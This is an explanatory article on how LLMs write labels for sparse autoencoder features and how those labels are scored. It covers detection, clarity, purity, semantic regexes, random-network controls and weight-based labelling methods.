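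Labels can also affect conclusions about the world outside the network. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Movva and others, who used learned features to predict restaurant ratings. A feature labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" was associated with lower ratings. If that label is wrong, the conclusion about restaurants is also wrong.

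### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. These numbers are often hard to interpret because each one helps represent many unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the concepts have to overlap.

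A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Its encoder calculates an activation for each feature, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, with negative results set to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the list:

rebuilt list = activation 1 × direction 1 + activation 2 × direction 2 + …

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the list accurately with few active features. Suppose the list is (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder needs two active features, with activations of 3 and 4. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the list from that one feature with an activation of 5. Researchers hope that each direction found this way matches a single concept.

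In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 or 128,000 features, with around 50 active at a time. Together they have about 21 million features, far too many for people to label.

### How an LLM writes the label

The usual procedure follows a 2023 study by Bills and others. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, record where a feature activates, and give an LLM the texts with the strongest activations. The LLM then describes what the texts have in common, typically in 10 to 20 tokens.

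*Semantic Regexes* compares two common prompts for getting an LLM to label a feature. The first gives the LLM five texts as lists of tokens with their activation values, and has it complete a sentence about the main thing the neuron finds. The second gives it 20 texts in ordinary form with the activating tokens marked. Labelling is cheap with either prompt. Using GPT-4o-mini to label all of the roughly 320,000 features in one set of autoencoders for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost less than $70.

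Even a coherent set of texts can get a poor label. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM's label with a shorter one written by people. The LLM's label was more detailed, but the feature's top texts suggested it was partly inaccurate.

### Rating the texts that activate a feature

Some researchers ask an LLM to rate how coherent a feature is. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 texts that activated each feature most and had it both write a description and give a score:

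| Score | Pattern in the texts |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, with no exceptions |
| 4 | Clear, with one or two exceptions |
| 3 | Clear overall, but with quite a few exceptions |
| 2 | A broad theme without much structure |
| 1 | No discernible pattern |

They scored 768 features, from three layers and two types of autoencoder, and found no significant difference between the types. They also checked some features by hand and found about 10% uninterpretable, which agreed with GPT-4o's scores. They did not check scores of 2 to 5 because they found it hard to tell them apart clearly.

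This score applies to the texts, not the label. If all 20 texts contain the name of a month, the feature should get a 5, even if GPT-4o labelled it "weather reports". The score also depends only on the strongest activations. A feature might activate strongly on months and weakly on people called April or June, and the top 20 texts wouldn't show the weak activations. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though their preferred type of autoencoder removes many weak activations.

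In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from 1 to 5, based on the ten texts that activated it most strongly. Features that activated on a single word or punctuation mark got low scores. Features rated as simpler tended to have closer counterparts in a second network with a different design, which gives the ratings some independent support.

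Ratings from 1 to 5 are still in use. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system that generates labels, has an LLM rate how consistent a feature's activations are. It shows the LLM a label as well as the texts, and warns it about vague labels such as "things" or "important words", which can be true of every text but uninformative.

### Testing whether a label predicts activations

A better test of a label is to try to predict the feature's activations from the label alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most. A separate copy then read the label and 100 other texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't, and guessed which ones activated it. The score is the share of correct guesses, so guessing at random would give 0.5. *Does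 higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same formula, which comes from SAEBench, a popular set of benchmarks.

Suppose a feature activates on the names of months, and we test three labels on ten active texts, three of which mention January, and ten random inactive texts, none of which mention a date or time:

| Label | Correct guesses for active texts | Correct guesses for inactive texts | Score |
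|---|---|---|---|
| "names of months" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| "dates and times" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| "the word January" | 3 | 10 | 0.65 |

The test detects the label that is too narrow but not the one that is too broad. In the opposite test, called clarity, an LLM writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. Suppose the LLM writes four texts for each label. All the texts for "names of months" and "the word January" activate the feature, but only one of those for "dates and times" does, because the others mention Tuesdays and 5 p.m.

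Clarity is calculated by comparing every written text with every random one and counting a tie as half a win. With four random texts that don't activate the feature, the texts written for "dates and times" win four of the 16 comparisons and tie 12, which gives (4 + 6) / 16 = 0.625. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the Gini index, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect result. The broad label gets 0.25 and the other two get 1. Only the correct label does well on both tests.

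Other tests look for other errors:

| Test | What the researchers do | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | An LLM predicts each token's activation from the label, and they correlate this with the real values | The label doesn't describe the feature's effect on the output |
| Detection | An LLM guesses which texts activate the feature | The label is too broad |
| Fuzzing | An LLM guesses whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature | The label is too broad |
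| Clarity | An LLM writes texts from the label, and they measure the activations | The label is too narrow |
| Responsiveness | They check whether texts that fit the label have higher activations than texts that don't | The feature has a second, unrelated meaning |
| Purity | They check whether the highest activations all belong to texts that fit the label | The label is slightly too broad |
| Faithfulness | They turn the feature up or off while the model writes, and an LLM judges which text fits the label | The label is wrong about what activates the feature |

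Responsiveness and purity are easy to confuse. Suppose that the month feature also activates on the name Ernest. Of ten texts, the four with the highest activations are, in order, a month, Ernest, a month and a month, and the feature is inactive on the other six. Responsiveness is a Gini index, like clarity. The three month texts have higher activations than the seven others in 19 of 21 pairwise comparisons, so responsiveness is 2 × 19/21 − 1 = 0.81. Purity is the average precision, which is the share of texts up to each month text's position that fit the label, averaged over the three month texts. This gives (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81.

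If we add 90 random inactive texts, responsiveness rises to 0.99 because the month texts all have higher activations than the random ones. Purity stays at 0.81. A developer who sees only responsiveness might conclude that the label is almost perfect, although the text with the second-highest activation has nothing to do with months.

Random inactive texts also make detection too easy. Suppose a rare feature is active in 100 of 100,000 texts, and its label matches those 100 and another 100 where the feature is inactive. Half of the label's matches are wrong, but a random sample of 50 inactive texts has only about a 5% chance of including even one of the wrong matches.

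*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and applies two sanity checks to their metrics. A good metric should give a lower score when a label leaves out cases it should cover (the Missing Labels Test) or covers too many (the Extra Labels Test). Most common metrics fail at least one check. Those that fail include recall on highly activating inputs, ROC AUC, and any score based on a mixture of top and random texts. Adding near misses to the usual evaluations, such as days of the week for a month feature, would make it harder for a broad label to score well.

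### A structured language for labels

Free-text labels can be wordy and ambiguous. *Semantic Regexes* replaces them with a small language based on regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text. The researchers developed the language by looking through thousands of features and adding an element whenever they found a common pattern it couldn't express.

| Element | Example | What it matches |
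|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Sequence | `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` | One element directly after another, as in "the color blue" |

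A label can also offer alternatives or include optional parts. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write labels in this language and in free text, then score them. They tested 100 features per layer in three sets of autoencoders, one for GPT-2 and two for Gemma-2-2B. These are the average scores for GPT-2:

| Test | Free text, 5 examples | Free text, 20 examples | Semantic regex, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
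| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

In all three sets, the structured labels came within the researchers' 5% margin of the better free-text method on clarity, but trailed it by 0.11 to 0.19 on purity and faithfulness. The paper describes the labels as performing on par with free text, which is a fair summary only for clarity.

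The structured labels did have other advantages. They were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 139 for the better free-text method, and more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same feature again from a different sample of texts, it wrote an identical structured label 33.6% of the time, while the better free-text method never produced the same label twice. Two features that both activate on the word "Advertisement" got the same structured label but different free-text ones, so someone searching the free-text labels for duplicates could have missed them.

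Structured labels also let researchers score a feature's complexity by counting the elements in its label. Across 1,000 features per layer, labels for features in later layers had more elements on average. They also had more fields, the most abstract type of element, and fewer lexemes. This fits other evidence that later layers represent more complex concepts.

These counts have the same weakness as complexity scores for formulas, since people can write the same pattern in several ways. An LLM may list "fruit" and "Fruit" separately for one feature and not for another. A long label can also mean that a feature is incoherent rather than complex. One feature's label was a list of unrelated items, including "by", "last", "then" and an arrow.

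### Whether people can use the labels

*Semantic Regexes* includes one of the few tests of such labels with people. Each of the 24 AI experts, all from the researchers' own organization, saw six of the 12 features, three with free-text labels and three with structured ones. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and calculated:

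score = highest activation of the three matching phrases − activation of the near miss

A high score means the person understood where the feature's boundary lies. This test is harder than rating a label, because a vague idea of the topic isn't enough to write a good near miss.

People did as well or better with the structured labels on nine of the 12 features. This is weak evidence that the structured format is better. If the formats were equally good, the structured one would still win on at least nine features about 7% of the time. The nine may also include ties, and only six people on average saw each label.

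The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One feature activated on "expected to", and its free-text label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, because it doesn't express anticipation, but it activated the feature strongly. The added detail was true of the phrase but irrelevant to the feature. Another participant took a label about times in the "p.m." format to mean any evening time and left out the "p.m.".

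Short labels caused mistakes too. For a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text label mentioned specific events, and people who read it wrote longer phrases that worked better.

The researchers included only features whose labels were accurate in both formats. They required a detection score above 75%, then checked the labels by hand. The study therefore compares ways of writing a good label and doesn't show how often a typical one would mislead people. It also had no group without labels and no group with swapped labels, so it can't show how much the labels helped. A person who sees only five top texts might do just as well.

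Human tests of this kind still seem to be very rare, and newer studies mostly use LLMs to make the predictions. If an LLM predicts activations well from a label, the label contains useful information, but a person might not find it. *Semantic Regexes* lists how well LLM scores agree with human judgments as a question for larger studies.

### Labels for random networks

A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. If labels for its features score as well as labels for a trained network's features, a high score can't be evidence that the trained network learned the concepts in its labels.

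In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. An earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference.

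In another control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random list of numbers. The network therefore received different input each time the same word appeared, which left nothing for a label to describe. The labels from this control scored close to chance, so the test does detect when features are completely meaningless.

The labels for random networks could be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that activates only on "because". An LLM can label this feature correctly, and another LLM can easily predict where it will activate. But the label only describes when the feature activates, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the network has learned something about causes.

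Heap and colleagues found that a simple measure does separate trained models from random ones: how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, most features kept responding to one or a few tokens. The researchers call this measure preliminary, and don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

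Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and fixed the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Gemma-2-2B, labels for the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

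This result is less dramatic than it sounds because the soft-frozen version is only partly random. Its encoder is fully trained, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. Features with a random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7. Still, a score that barely changes under this tight restriction can't show that the autoencoder found the right directions.

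The researchers also tested whether sparse autoencoders recover features that are known in advance. They generated artificial data from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An accurate label for a feature that matches no true direction would describe an artifact of the autoencoder.

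### Testing features and labels by intervention

Researchers can find out what a feature does by changing its activation and seeing how the model's output changes. The texts that activate the feature don't show this. Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL, which checks whether one fact can be changed without changing others. Researchers copy some of the feature activations for "Tokyo" into "Paris". If this works, the model says that Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

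The soft-frozen autoencoders did as well as normal ones on this test (0.73 and 0.72), and those with fixed random directions scored about 0.6. Changing the output in a controlled way is therefore not enough to show that the features are meaningful. The test also can't show whether a label is right, because an automatic search picks the features to copy without using labels.

*Semantic Regexes* tests faithfulness by having the model continue random texts with the feature turned up and with it turned off. An LLM then judges whether the continuations fit the label. The average scores were low, between 0.28 and 0.52, and varied widely from feature to feature. But a low score doesn't prove that the label is wrong. A feature that activates on months might mainly make the model more likely to write a year or a day number next. "Names of months" would then correctly describe what activates the feature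 but not its effect. Such features need two labels, one for what activates them and one for their effect.

### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. If someone tests each of a sparse autoencoder's 24,576 features for a link to an unrelated topic at the usual 5% level, about 1,200 will appear to have one.

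Correcting for the number of tests fixes only the simplest cases. An effect can be far too large to be chance and still appear in random networks. The paper therefore proposes comparing the result with the same analysis of several randomized networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose the labels for a trained network average 0.90, and three of 20 random networks reach 0.90 or more. Then p = 4/21 = 0.19, which is no evidence that training made a difference. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

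The paper tries this on probes rather than labels. Probes are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could predict whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In a test of whether Pythia represents where places are on a map, the last layers clearly beat them. The comparison therefore doesn't reject every result, and it can show which layers have learned something.

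Several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. If the texts that most strongly activate a feature are "March 2020", "June 1944" and "July 1969", then "names of months", "words before a year" and "dates of historic events" all fit. Testing the feature on "see you in June" and "the winter of 1944" would distinguish between them, but more texts like the first three would not. A labelling system normally returns a single label, so readers can't tell that others fit equally well. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit.

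Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems, but the paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections. Others judge an explanation by whether it is useful in practice, and the paper replies that a test of usefulness also needs a control. Its framework excludes studies of what people understand, because they examine the reader rather than the network.

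### The case for automated scores

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports its use of automated scores by citing earlier studies in which such scores agreed closely with people's assessments of how interpretable neurons are. It uses the scores to compare a language model in which only some neurons can be active at once with ordinary dense models. For each of 100 neurons per model, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label and used it to classify 20 new texts. The sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same prediction error and 0.667 for one of the same width.

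A gap that large shows that the scores can distinguish some networks from others, which is consistent with the results from random networks. Labels for the sparse model's neurons predict activations better, so a reader can learn more from them about when each neuron is active. The gap doesn't show whether the sparse model has also learned more meaningful concepts, but a random version of the same model could help answer that.

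Another concern is that the same LLM often both writes and scores the labels. *Semantic Regexes* defends this by arguing that checking a label is easier than writing one, and that the LLM scores each label with no memory of writing it. The researchers also repeated their tests on 520 features with the larger GPT-4o in both roles, and concluded that the choice of LLM did not affect the comparison between formats.

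Their figures only partly support this. Structured labels scored slightly higher than the weaker free-text method on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness with GPT-4o-mini, but slightly lower on all three with GPT-4o. The free-text method's lead on purity grew from 0.05 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.10 with GPT-4o. These differences are small compared with the variation between features, but a developer choosing between two similar formats could reach a different conclusion with a different LLM.

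The critics don't reject the scores either. Heap and colleagues call them "useful but insufficient", and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. Both want researchers to report a random baseline next to the score. A label score of 0.90 means much more if the random baseline scores 0.60 than if it scores 0.88.

### Labels based on weights

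Labels might be more reliable if they were based on the network's computation as well as on example texts. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that the token with the highest activation isn't always the one that caused it. A feature might activate on "he" because of a name several words earlier. An LLM shown only the highlighted "he" may write a vague label such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

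WeightLens is the first of two methods for labelling features in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its numbers. It doesn't need an LLM or a collection of texts. It looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature in the weights, either directly or through features in earlier layers, then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. For features that respond to particular words, its labels matched or beat those from existing methods.

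The second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to an activation and hides the rest of the text before passing it to an LLM. It also samples texts from the whole range of activations, not just the highest, and groups them by the parts of the network that caused the activation. If a feature activates on months and on the name Ernest for different reasons, the LLM can describe each group separately before combining the descriptions.

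These methods give a learned feature a lineage closer to that of an engineered one, since part of the label comes from the computation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses new systems that move in the opposite direction, producing fluent English about a model's whole internal state instead of a short label for each feature. It compares them to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine whose inventor convinced audiences by showing them what was supposedly inside.
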